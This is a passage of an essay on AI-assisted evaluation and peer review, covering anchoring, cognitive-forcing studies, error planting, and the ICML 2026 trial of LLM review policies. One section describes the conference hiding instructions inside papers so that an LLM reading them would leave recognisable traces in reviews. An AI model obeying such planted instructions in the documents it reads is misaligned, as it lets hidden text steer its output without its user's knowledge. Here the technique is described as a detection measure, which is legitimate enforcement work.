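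Another argument concerns what a verdict has to be based on. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed over the fence. A court that held one of the 1,000 liable on that figure alone would have a 95% chance of being right, yet most people would find the verdict unjust because the court had no evidence about what that person did. Legal philosophers have long discussed such cases, which suggest that people are owed more than accuracy. But the concert-goer lacks a verdict based on their own conduct, and a candidate can get the equivalent from an LLM that reads their whole script, though not from a tired examiner who guesses the grade from the first page.

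Someone must still answer for a verdict, but it need not be the person who marked the script. A candidate who complains needs someone who understands the grade and has the power to change it. Human judgement doesn't guarantee that such a person will be available. Another reader in the Times Higher Education debate complained that the UK's research panels destroy their records, so nobody can challenge their decisions.

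Many respondents in the AAAI survey objected on principle that AI undermines the trust and human effort that give peer review its value. This objection has some merit, since a student who has spent a month on a dissertation may want a person to have read it. It is most convincing when the writer and reader know each other and the reader has time. It is less convincing at a conference that requires its authors to review, where a paper may get forty minutes from a stranger who resents the task.

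The argument least affected by the machine's accuracy is about who decides what counts as good. A pollster who could predict every election perfectly would give us no reason to stop voting, because voters choose who should govern as well as estimating it. A field also makes a choice when it decides that a neglected question matters, as does a funder who decides that a training programme owes something to the people who dropped out. A machine could predict these choices without having any authority to make them. Caroline Ball, a librarian who contributed to the same debate, worries that using commercial AI tools would give this authority to companies with different priorities. However, most verdicts apply a standard that somebody has already chosen, and the argument gives no reason for a person to apply it 10,000 times.

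The simple reply to all these reasons is that people who are judged are owed an accurate verdict before anything else. If the exam board keeps its human markers, 800 candidates get the wrong grade instead of 300. "A person read your script" is a poor answer to one of the extra 500 who has lost a university place, and that kind of answer would be worse for a patient whose cancer was missed. Those who value human judgement for its own sake are often the evaluators, but its mistakes harm the people they evaluate.

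This reply seems right where there is a fact to get right and a way to check it, as with a fracture or an arithmetic paper. The errors also need to be spread fairly. If most of the machine's 300 wrong grades went to candidates who write in an unusual style, the lower total would be little comfort to them. The reply doesn't apply where the dispute is over the standard itself. In the report on the training programme, the word "effective" is neither accurate nor inaccurate until someone decides whether the 60 dropouts count. Once the funder has decided, an LLM might apply that decision to a hundred programmes more reliably than Ines does on her twelfth report of the day, and the dropouts would have no reason to prefer Ines.

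## Ways of working that keep the evaluator thinking

An evaluator's judgement still matters where nobody has decided whether to include participants who dropped out, or where an LLM might omit them. But even an evaluator with good judgement may not use it after reading a convincing draft.

An evaluator or employer can adopt the eight practices in the table without a new rule or a better LLM. Researchers have tested some of them in experiments, though rarely with professional evaluators. The others are based on advice and experience.

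| Practice | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a provisional verdict before opening any AI output | Anchoring | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Give the LLM notes instead of asking for its opinion | The LLM chooses the points | Indirect |
| Have the LLM criticise a finished evaluation | Vague comments, misreadings | A large randomised trial, but not of verdicts |
| Trace every claim to its source | Invented or distorted statements | Advice and users' accounts |
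| List what the draft leaves out | Omissions | Advice |
| Plant known errors | Nobody knows how many errors the checker misses | Researchers measure checking this way, but its effect at work is untested |
| Do a share of cases without AI | Lost or missing skill | Advice |
| Decide in advance which cases never to delegate | Delegating work that nobody can check | Advice |

### Deciding before looking

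Ines reads the records and writes down a provisional verdict with her reasons before she opens the draft. For the training programme, she might write: "Not shown to be effective. Results are missing for 60 of the 200. I would think again if many more than 23 of them turned out to have jobs." The last sentence is probably the most useful, because if the draft reaches the opposite verdict, she can check whether it contains new information about the 60 or is only a better-written case for the 62%. The note takes a few minutes to write, but she has to do the two hours of reading first.

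Software can enforce this order. Cognitive forcing is any step in a tool or procedure that makes people think before they see or accept AI output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it picked the wrong ingredient to replace a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

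When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. People with one of the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing designs prevented a little less than half of the drop in correct answers.

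Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient about as often with the forcing designs as without them (57% against 56%). This suggests that forcing also led people to reject a few more good suggestions. If the AI had made fewer mistakes, forcing might have made them less accurate overall. Deciding first worked no better than waiting or clicking a button, so the experiment is better evidence for making people pause than for having them write down a verdict.

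The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. But average ratings differed only slightly. When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the forcing designs 3.62 and the simpler ones 3.78, a difference that could have been chance. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to be more willing to put up with the extra effort. That seems plausible for a doctor with time to spare, but *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that many professionals have productivity targets, and that their employers can buy a rival tool that doesn't slow anyone down.

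Later results are less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs failed especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that forcing was, on average, more helpful to people who do enjoy it. A 2022 blog post, *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, had already advised caution about "small nudge, big effect" claims for these designs.

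Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested something closer to an AI-drafted evaluation. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and put errors in three of them. Before judging whether a draft was ready, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

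People who considered assumptions accepted fewer of the faulty drafts than people who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from those who had no exercise. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise. Because the two analyses conflict, the study only weakly supports either exercise. Participants found combining the exercises most helpful, although it did not produce the best results.

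The researchers also watched 12 people work. Seven did not look at the source material until the AI had produced its plan and draft, and the exercises often led people to go back to it. For an evaluator, that may be the main benefit. A question about assumptions probably helps Ines only if it makes her open the enrolment list instead of answering from the draft.

Deciding first may help least with difficult cases. De Jong describes earlier research in which people engaged with forcing when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If Ines had to evaluate a flood barrier, her provisional verdict might be mostly a guess. A written verdict can also become an anchor, because people don't like to admit they were wrong. Calling it provisional and saying what would change it should make it easier to abandon.

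### Giving the machine notes

If Ines asks an LLM "Is this programme effective?", she leaves it to the LLM to select which facts to discuss. She makes most of that choice herself when she gives the LLM her own notes and asks it to turn them into paragraphs.

Notes work better when they contain reasons. An LLM might expand the note "Dropouts" into a harmless paragraph about how common dropping out is. "The verdict depends on 60 people we know nothing about" is much harder to expand into the wrong report. Since LLMs can turn a short list of points into a review four times as long, Ines should also tell it to use only her points and to put anything it adds in brackets. It may not mark everything, so she still has to check the result against her notes.

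There is little direct evidence about this practice. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier tool, ReviewFlow, which helped inexperienced peer reviewers partly by turning their notes into outlines. Their reviews were better structured and covered more, but the reviewers still struggled to produce substantial criticism. Someone still has to form doubts about a paper before a tool can organise them.

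The drawback is that Ines has to finish thinking before she gets any help. Some people find out what they think by drafting, and they may do better to write a rough version of the whole report than a neat list of notes.

### Asking for criticism of a finished evaluation

An evaluator can also write the whole evaluation and then ask an LLM to point out unclear sentences, unsupported claims and missing considerations. That way, the evaluator still does whatever thinking comes from writing. It is best to tell the LLM not to rewrite anything, because a rewritten report is another AI draft to check.

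The largest test of this arrangement took place at ICLR 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system that compared each finished review with the paper and sent private comments to the reviewer about an hour after submission. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms and did not show it the reviewer's scores. They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews and sent feedback on 18,946 of them. Most of the other selected reviews needed none.

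Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, so the feedback probably prompted about 17 in every 100 reviewers to revise. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, and the system pointed out a table in the paper that seemed to contain the answer. The reviewer then asked about a newer version of Llama.

Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues picked these reviews from those whose reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe a typical review. Across all reviewers selected for feedback, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group. Authors also wrote about 6% longer replies to these reviewers.

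The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. This fits the system's purpose. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* says the feedback was meant to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against the paper. The result is mildly reassuring if the worry is that an AI critic will decide the verdict. But the trial did not measure whether the verdicts were right, and a reviewer who had misjudged a paper could have used the feedback to express the same mistake more clearly.

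Chen and colleagues later surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had used the tool and interviewed nine of them. The researchers found no sign that the feedback had made reviewers feel less ownership of their reviews or less accountable for them. One reviewer reported "some language changes, but not my decisions". In the survey, 57% said they had revised a review, about twice the share in the trial, so the volunteers were probably keener than most reviewers.

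Many reviewers thought the AI's comments were too general. Experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, either because they had less to fix or because they were overconfident. One interviewee compared the AI to a critic and refused to reopen a finished review. An evaluator could avoid this reluctance by asking for criticism before submitting the review, while changing it still feels like part of the job.

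The complaint about general comments concerns a system built on a 2024 model. In October 2026, King and Worthington reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts "by every measure we could construct". A current LLM should therefore be a much better critic, and its comments will be harder to ignore. If it makes a good objection to the verdict, Ines should check the objection against the records and write down why she did or didn't change her mind.

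She also has to be able to dismiss bad objections. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* is a blog post by a reviewer who built an AI agent to write deliberately destructive reviews, so that authors could test their papers before submission. The agent reviewed a paper that NeurIPS had chosen for an oral presentation, and its review could plausibly have got the paper rejected. An LLM can find twenty faults in almost anything if asked. It doesn't prove much when a tool raises no objections, either. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*, which announces a similar trial at ACL Rolling Review for papers on language technology, warns that a review the tool doesn't flag isn't necessarily good.

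NeurIPS designed an experiment for its 2026 reviews that should show more about how people work with an LLM while reviewing. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with an LLM on the reviewing site and very little guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers wrote them. The organisers also record everything the reviewers type and all the LLM's replies.

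In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) promises to publish blog posts about its experiments, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The comparison between the two AI groups could be the most useful result, because it may show whether guidance changes what reviewers ask for. The area chairs' ratings will be harder to interpret, because an area chair may well prefer a fluent review by someone who let the LLM find all the weaknesses. Telling whether the reviewer or the LLM judged the paper will require the recorded conversations.

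### Tracing claims and looking for omissions

Ines traces a draft's claims by finding the record behind each one and deleting or rewriting any claim that has none. This would catch an invented quotation or a nonexistent plaintiff. Tracing takes less time if the LLM gives a row number, page or exact quotation with each claim, but Ines still needs to open the record rather than treat the reference as proof.

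References like these are better for checking than long explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which AI explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Ines can use a row number to find the figure directly, but an argument about why 62% is impressive is one more thing she has to assess.

Insisting on sources can exclude true points that are hard to source. The ICLR system had to quote the paper directly before suggesting that a reviewer had misunderstood it, so it rarely made such suggestions. This is usually acceptable for a draft that somebody will sign, because Ines can add a true point that the LLM left out more safely than she can leave in a false one.

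An LLM can do some of the tracing. The ICML reviewer with the destructive agent also used an LLM to check whether a paper's figures were comparable with those in its appendix and in the papers it cited. The reviewer admits to skimming over this check when tired, and says the LLM helped catch unfair comparisons several times. This is one person's experience, but the task suits an LLM because the reviewer can confirm each discrepancy by looking at two tables.

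To find what a draft leaves out, Ines has to start from the evidence. Tracing won't reveal dropouts that the draft never mentions, unless she happens to ask what the 62% is a percentage of. She closes the draft, goes back to the records, and lists the facts that would change the verdict or that the people affected would object to leaving out. Then she looks for each one in the draft. If 200 people enrolled, she also checks that the report accounts for all 200.

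She could ask the LLM what it left out, and it might mention the dropouts. But if it left them out because it treated them as unimportant, it may leave them off the list too, so she should make her own list first. There don't seem to be any experiments on whether evaluators find more omissions this way.

### Planting errors

Checkers can't tell from their own work how many errors they miss. An employer can find out by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many the checker catches, much as Ghosh and colleagues did in their experiment. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags.

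Suppose the consultancy plants 20 errors in Ines's drafts over three months and she catches eight. Her detection rate is 40%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. This shows that Ines misses a lot of errors, but not that she is worse at catching them than a colleague who caught ten.

The planted errors have to resemble the ones the LLM makes. Changing 62% to 72% tests whether the evaluator checks figures. To test whether she notices omissions, the consultancy could take a good draft and remove the paragraph about the dropouts. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and correct every one before the report goes out, so that none of them reach the funder.

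Planting errors also changes what it measures. At 12 drafts a day and an error rate of 2%, Ines receives about five serious errors a month. Six or seven planted errors a month would more than double the number she could find, which may keep her more alert while the planting continues. Her score may therefore overstate how well she checks after it stops. If the consultancy uses the scores to punish people, she may also spend more time hunting for planted errors and less on whether the report makes sense.

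### Keeping some work free of AI

An evaluator who does a share of cases alone practises the whole job. Choosing those cases at random matters, because people would otherwise keep the easy ones for themselves. Suppose Ines, a careful evaluator who reads all the records, saves 45 minutes per report by using an AI draft. If she writes one report in ten without it, she loses an average of 4.5 minutes per report, which is little time to spend on staying in practice if this works.

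We don't know whether this works, and no trial seems to have compared different shares of AI-free work. The Polish endoscopists did worse than before on their days without AI, but nobody had planned those days as practice. A colleague or an LLM should check Ines's AI-free reports before she signs them, so that she finds out what she missed. The check also protects the people she evaluates from getting a worse report because she was practising.

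The AI-free cases should be whole cases. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish narrow deskilling, such as getting slower at mental arithmetic, from broad deskilling, which LLMs may cause by helping with reasoning, writing and judgement at once. A weekly exercise in calculating percentages would not maintain Ines's ability to decide whom to count.

Better decisions during an experiment don't show that people keep their skills. Most forcing experiments last a single session. The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes and never removed the AI for good. Suppose Ines sees the question "Who is missing from these figures?" on her screen before every report, and she finds the dropouts every time for a year. She may have learned to ask the question herself, or she may depend on seeing it. Her accuracy would be the same in either case until somebody removed the question.

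De Jong raises the same worry, and adds that people may get so used to a prompt that they answer it without thinking, as they do with computer warnings. Even the gain in accuracy would then fade. One of the few long-term studies de Jong cites found that whether chess players improved or stagnated depended on how they used the AI's feedback. Unlike chess players, who learn the result of each game, evaluators usually don't find out whether their judgements were right.

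Some cases shouldn't go to an LLM, and Ines should choose them before they arrive, because with twelve reports waiting, almost any case looks suitable for delegation. A sensible list would include cases where she could not recognise a bad draft, cases where nobody has agreed on the standard, and cases where the person evaluated could lose a lot and has no real way to appeal. If the LLM is known to be more accurate than she is at some kinds of case, she should think hard before keeping those cases from it.

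An organisation can also reserve a stage of the work for people. Besides keeping scores out of its AI reviews, AAAI told its reviewers in advance that people alone would decide which papers went on to the second phase. That was easy to enforce because the organisers controlled the system. Private resolutions are weaker, since Kim and colleagues found that some reviewers broke a conference's rules on LLMs, and reviewers may break their own rules even more easily.

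### One report from first reading to signature

Suppose Ines evaluates the training programme again, this time with a reasonable deadline. She has evaluated similar programmes before, so this one isn't on her list of cases never to delegate, and it isn't one of the reports she has to do alone. She asks the funder what "effective" should mean, and they agree that it should cover everyone who enrolled.

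She spends two hours on the records, starting with the enrolment list. It has 200 names, but the results cover only 140 people, so she knows about the 60 dropouts before she opens an LLM. She looks for them in the other files and finds that 41 filled in a form when they left, but that nobody recorded whether they found work.

In the next 15 minutes she writes a provisional verdict that the records do not show that the programme is effective, and adds the notes that support it. She gives the notes and the anonymised records to an LLM her employer has approved. She tells it to write the report from her notes, give a row number for every claim and put any additions in brackets.

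The draft adds one sentence: "Many participants left because classes clashed with their shifts." Ines follows the row numbers to the leaving forms and finds that 12 people mentioned shifts. She changes the sentence to "Of the 41 people who gave a reason for leaving, 12 mentioned their shifts." She can defend this version, which Tomas could not do with the original. Tracing all the claims takes 20 minutes.

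She then closes the draft and spends ten minutes listing what else could change the verdict. She had seen in the records that nine of the 87 jobs lasted less than a month, but had left this out of her notes. She now reports the nine jobs but leaves the rate unchanged, because nobody recorded how long the comparison group's jobs lasted. Removing short jobs from only one group would be the same kind of mistake as leaving the dropouts out of only one group.

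Finally, she asks the LLM for the strongest objections to the report. It gives five. The report already answers three, and a fourth misreads a table. The fifth is that some people in the comparison group might have taken a different course, which would make the 55% a poor guide to what happens without training. The records can't settle this, so she adds it as a limitation. Her verdict is still the one she wrote down at the start. After 15 minutes on the objections, she reads the report once more and signs it.

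If she had been tired and missed the dropouts on the first reading, she might still have noticed them when she traced the 62% to 87 out of 140, when she tried to account for everyone who enrolled, or when the LLM listed its objections. But these chances are not independent. If she had already assumed that the 140 people were everyone, she could have overlooked the gap each time, and her notes would have led the LLM to write only about those 140.

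The whole procedure takes three hours, as long as Ines would need to read the records and write the report without AI, but the report may be better. She could instead write the report herself and use the LLM only for the objections, which would take 15 minutes longer and leave her with no AI draft to check.

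## Rules that allow assistance but reserve judgement

Nobody makes Ines write her provisional verdict first or list what the draft leaves out. A conference with 17,000 reviewers can't rely on all of them to be this careful, so it sets rules. Many of these rules let an LLM help with reading and wording but require a person to do the judging. In 2026, ICML ran the largest experiment on such rules, randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to either a rule of this kind or a complete ban.

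### Two policies at one conference

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* why the organisers reconsidered. Some senior researchers told them a total ban was unrealistic, while others stressed the damage done when reviewers leave the reviewing to a machine. The organisers also surveyed past reviewers. In the survey closest to the final design, which only 74 people answered, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use an LLM. The organisers decided to have both policies.

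ICML's conservative policy prohibited LLMs at every stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. It did not let them ask an LLM to assess the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review. Reviewers could not ask for a summary of the paper either. A summary can lead readers to a verdict without stating one, and the organisers thought that asking for one would weaken human assessment.

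ICML also published a sample workflow. The reviewer reads the paper, using the LLM for any questions about the mathematics, then writes down the strengths, the weaknesses and an overall judgement with three main reasons, all without the LLM. The reviewer returns to the LLM only after that, to polish the review. This resembles recording a provisional verdict before opening an AI draft, except that the reviewer can use the LLM while reading.

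The organisers hesitated to let reviewers polish their reviews with an LLM, because AI-sounding prose would then no longer prove that a reviewer had broken the rules. They still allowed it because about 70% of the people surveyed said they were likely to use an LLM that way, and about 40% said that losing help with writing would hamper them.

Authors could insist on the ban for their paper only if those among them who were also reviewers agreed to work under it. They did so for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Only 16.2% of reviewers preferred the ban, and half said they would accept either policy.

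### The trial

Kim and colleagues compared the policies in two ways. The first used the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy. The conference moved a random 10% of these to the ban. It accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the others. On a scale from 1 to 6, the moved papers scored 3.31 on average and the others scored 3.32.

In this comparison, a paper under the permissive policy could also have reviewers working under the ban, which would make the two groups more alike. The other comparison avoids this problem by randomising reviewers who had said they would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLMs. The conference put 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. For 940 papers, there was at least one reviewer from each group, so differences between papers could not affect the result. The permissive group's scores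 were 0.002 points higher, which is practically nothing.

Reviews under the permissive policy were between 5.5% and 7% longer. In the comparison of papers, area chairs also rated them slightly better, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved this advantage, and the comparison of reviewers showed no difference in quality. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated reviews more highly when they were padded with useless text, so the area chairs may simply have been rewarding length.

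Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026*, call the result for scores "quite surprising". They had planned to compensate if either policy proved harsher on papers, and were relieved that they didn't have to.

### Who broke the rules

In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one prohibited use, most commonly brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%). The permissive policy neither allowed nor prohibited using an LLM to check whether the paper was technically correct, and 40.7% of reviewers under it said they had done this, including some who also admitted to a prohibited use.

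Besides their workload, reviewers blamed uncertainty about the limits. One wrote that it was "unclear if certain activity is allowed or should be allowed". The complaint is fair, because a reviewer is allowed to ask what a theorem means, but asking whether its proof works is arguably a request for an assessment, and one question leads naturally to the other. On the training programme, Ines might ask an LLM how the staff had defined "finished" and, two questions later, ask whether it was right to count only the people who had finished.

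Of the reviewers who used an LLM, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully", and 82.6% stood behind at least every substantive claim in their reviews. The experiments on checking give reason to doubt that this care caught most of the errors. Survey respondents were also better reviewers than average, since 41% had won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers.

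The conference enforced the ban by hiding instructions in the papers so that an LLM would leave recognisable traces in a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the conference found traces in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these, 398 were reviewing because they were the nominated reviewer for a paper of their own, and the conference rejected the 497 papers concerned, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer could therefore have written an excellent review and still had a paper rejected, which would also have penalised co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

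The penalty has a good justification, because the conference had not forced the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy, and authors who had insisted on the ban were entitled to expect reviewers to follow it. But the 506 made up only about one in 20 of the reviewers under the ban, whereas more than one in five survey respondents admitted to breaking it, even though the survey excluded people the conference had caught. The organisers acknowledged that the method mostly caught people who gave an LLM the whole paper and pasted its answer into their review. Someone who asked an LLM whether to reject the paper and then wrote up its reasons in their own words would probably have escaped detection, although they had handed over more of the judgement than someone who pasted in a polished paragraph.

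Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through a commercial classifier of AI-written text. Among randomly assigned reviewers, it classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. So the ban changed reviewers' behaviour, but not by much. The classifier makes mistakes, and detectors often label a human review as AI-written when an LLM has only polished it, so these figures don't show how many reviewers let an LLM do the judging.

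### What a difference of zero can show

The difference in scores on the same paper was 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). Moving reviewers who would accept either policy from the ban to the permissive policy therefore seems to change their average score by less than a tenth of a point, even with all the rule-breaking included.

It is a much less clear answer for someone who wants to know what using an LLM does to a reviewer's score, because many people under the ban used one and some under the permissive policy didn't. Suppose using an LLM raises a reviewer's score by half a point, but the policy changes whether only one reviewer in ten uses one. The average score will then rise by only 0.05, which this trial could not distinguish from zero. To estimate the effect of use, we have to divide the difference in scores by the difference in use:

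effect of using an LLM = difference in scores / difference in the share using one

The difficulty is that there are two very different estimates of how far the policies changed LLM use.

| Measure of LLM use | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy | Gap | Effects on the score that the trial can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the classifier did not class as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | −0.52 to 0.55 |
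| Reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69 points | −0.10 to 0.10 |

If the classifier's gap is right, using an LLM could move a reviewer's score by about half a point in either direction. That would be a large effect, roughly two-thirds of the standard deviation of the papers' average scores. If the survey's gap is right, the effect is at most about a tenth of a point.

Both gaps have problems. The classifier's figures come from the right group, the reviewers in the randomised comparison, but the classifier can't detect a reviewer who used an LLM only to understand the paper. Sampling error alone could plausibly make the gap as small as seven points, and the limits would then be about a full point either way. The survey covers every kind of use, but its respondents were volunteers, and many of them had chosen their policy. Among reviewers who got the policy they asked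 for, the classifier found a gap of 30 points, more than twice the gap among the randomised reviewers. The survey's 69-point gap is therefore probably too large for the randomised group, and the true gap is likely to lie between the two rows.

The division also assumes that the policies affected scores only through LLM use, which would be false if reviewers who resented the ban scored papers more harshly. It further assumes that nobody used an LLM more because of the ban. Even if both assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to reviewers whose LLM use the policy changed. Reviewers who would have used an LLM under any rule don't affect the estimate, and they may be the ones who delegate the most.

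The trial is even less informative about AI drafts. Most reviewers who used an LLM had it polish their text or explain the paper, and only 16.2% of those under the permissive policy said they had used one to draft an outline or any part of the review. If this figure also holds for the randomised reviewers, and nobody under the ban used an LLM for drafting, then drafting could have raised the scores given by those who did it by 0.4 points without taking the overall difference outside the confidence interval. So the trial doesn't contradict Sharma and colleagues, who found that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR gave the same paper scores about 0.24 points higher. On ICML's shorter scale that would be about 0.13 points, which is outside the limits in the second row of the table but well inside those in the first.

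Equal average scores don't show equally good judgement, either. LLMs could lead reviewers to overrate some papers and underrate others without changing the average. Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

### Bans and limits on particular tasks

Other conferences and journals have chosen different rules. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) covers the reviewer rules at 111 of them, as of May 2026.

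| Rule for reviewers | AI and language-technology conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| AI prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| The venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

Medical journals are much stricter. Of the 18 that allow some uses of AI, 15 forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript. This probably has more to do with confidentiality than with judgement. An unpublished clinical study may contain information about patients, and a journal can't control what happens to it on a software company's computers.

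A ban is the easiest rule to understand, and in principle it keeps all of the judgement with the reviewer, but many reviewers at ICML ignored it. Some survey respondents argued that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others thought a ban was the only rule worth having, because any permission would gradually expand until the LLM was writing the whole review.

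The trial doesn't settle this argument. A larger share of reviewers admitted to breaking the permissive policy than the ban, which seems to support those who expect permissions to expand. But polishing a sentence with an LLM was enough to break the ban, while breaking the permissive policy required something closer to delegating judgement. A fairer comparison would count only the reviewers under each policy who let an LLM do some of the judging, such as finding a paper's weaknesses.

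Publishers that allow AI for some tasks set different limits. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the language, clarity and structure of a report they have written themselves, but forbids them to share the manuscript with it. Elsevier's rule is stricter than ICML's permissive policy and may protect judgement better. When Saha and colleagues gave LLMs the paper as well as the review, the "polished" reviews more often contained new criticisms. An LLM that has seen only Ines's finished report can still make it sound more certain than she intended, but it has no records to draw new arguments from.

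However, this rule also forbids some of the most useful help. The reviewer who had an LLM compare a paper's figures with those in its appendix did so to catch errors that a tired person would miss. Elsevier would not allow this, and it is unclear whether ICML's permissive policy would. A conference could decide such cases in advance by publishing a longer list of examples, which many ICML respondents asked for. The list would need regular updates, because people will find new uses for LLMs faster than a committee can discuss them.

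### Disclosure and responsibility

In 2026, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM, even for grammar, and held them responsible for everything in their reviews. It did not explicitly prohibit them from generating a whole review, but warned that a reviewer who did so would be responsible for any false statements in it and any breach of the paper's confidentiality. The conference could reject the reviewer's own submissions for either offence.

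Disclosure helps a reader decide how closely to check a review, but it doesn't make reviewers do more of the judging. PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of papers that have not yet appeared in a journal, has had this problem. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, writes that some people there did not declare reviews that seemed to be AI-written, while others properly declared their use of AI but published several reviews very quickly. PREreview is now expanding its policy and says it expects all reviews to have human authors.

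People may also stay silent if they expect to be penalised for disclosing AI use. In a worldwide survey of more than 48,000 people that Kim and colleagues cite, over half of employees said they had concealed their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. A rule that requires disclosure but treats it as an admission of wrongdoing will probably get few disclosures. The incentive to lie also differs between ICML's ban and ICLR's rule. A reviewer who used AI to polish a review could have a paper rejected for admitting it at ICML, but for hiding it at ICLR.

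What people disclose also matters, because "I used an LLM" describes both Ruth, who had one polish her report, and Karl, who signed what one wrote. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which a reviewer could explain, for example, that an LLM had helped verify a particular theorem. For the training programme, the most informative entry would be who first noticed the dropouts. Karl could still lie on such a form, but he would have to invent a specific story and be ready to answer questions about it.

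Nearly every policy also makes the signer responsible for the whole evaluation, which is fair only if the signer has the time and the evidence to check it. Many ICML respondents wanted conferences to concentrate on holding reviewers responsible and stop trying to find out who had used an LLM. They suggested penalties for bad reviews, such as bans of several years on submitting papers. A conference can enforce responsibility without knowing how a reviewer worked, and the rule won't go out of date when the tools change.

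The weakness of these rules is that some failures are much easier to prove than others. ICML threatens disciplinary action over invented content, and an area chair can show in a few minutes that a cited paper doesn't exist. Showing that a reviewer never considered a paper's main contribution is far harder, because the review might look the same if the reviewer had considered it and found it unimportant. A rule that punishes only visible errors gives reviewers more reason to check their citations than to look for omissions.

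### Official tools and smaller workloads

ICML respondents also asked for a conference-run LLM that would log reviewers' prompts and perform only a limited set of tasks. Such a tool would keep papers confidential and give every reviewer the same help. It could also block questions about whether a paper deserves acceptance, whereas a written rule relies on reviewers not to ask them. ACL Rolling Review's trial tool and the LLMs in NeurIPS's experiment are steps toward such a tool.

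An official tool doesn't stop a reviewer from opening ChatGPT in another window. Kim and colleagues cite a study of an organisation whose workers preferred a commercial product to the approved internal ones. A reviewer who knows that the organisers may read the record of conversations could also be too embarrassed to ask what a basic term means, and asking such questions is one of the best uses of an LLM.

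Some conferences may go further and have an AI write its own reviews, as AAAI did. In a survey on whether ICML should try labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, 53.9% of respondents supported some form of pilot and 29.9% opposed it. The AI reviews would not influence human reviewers' judgement as long as reviewers formed their own opinions before reading them. A conference that controls the review website can ensure this by hiding the AI review until the reviewer has submitted a score.

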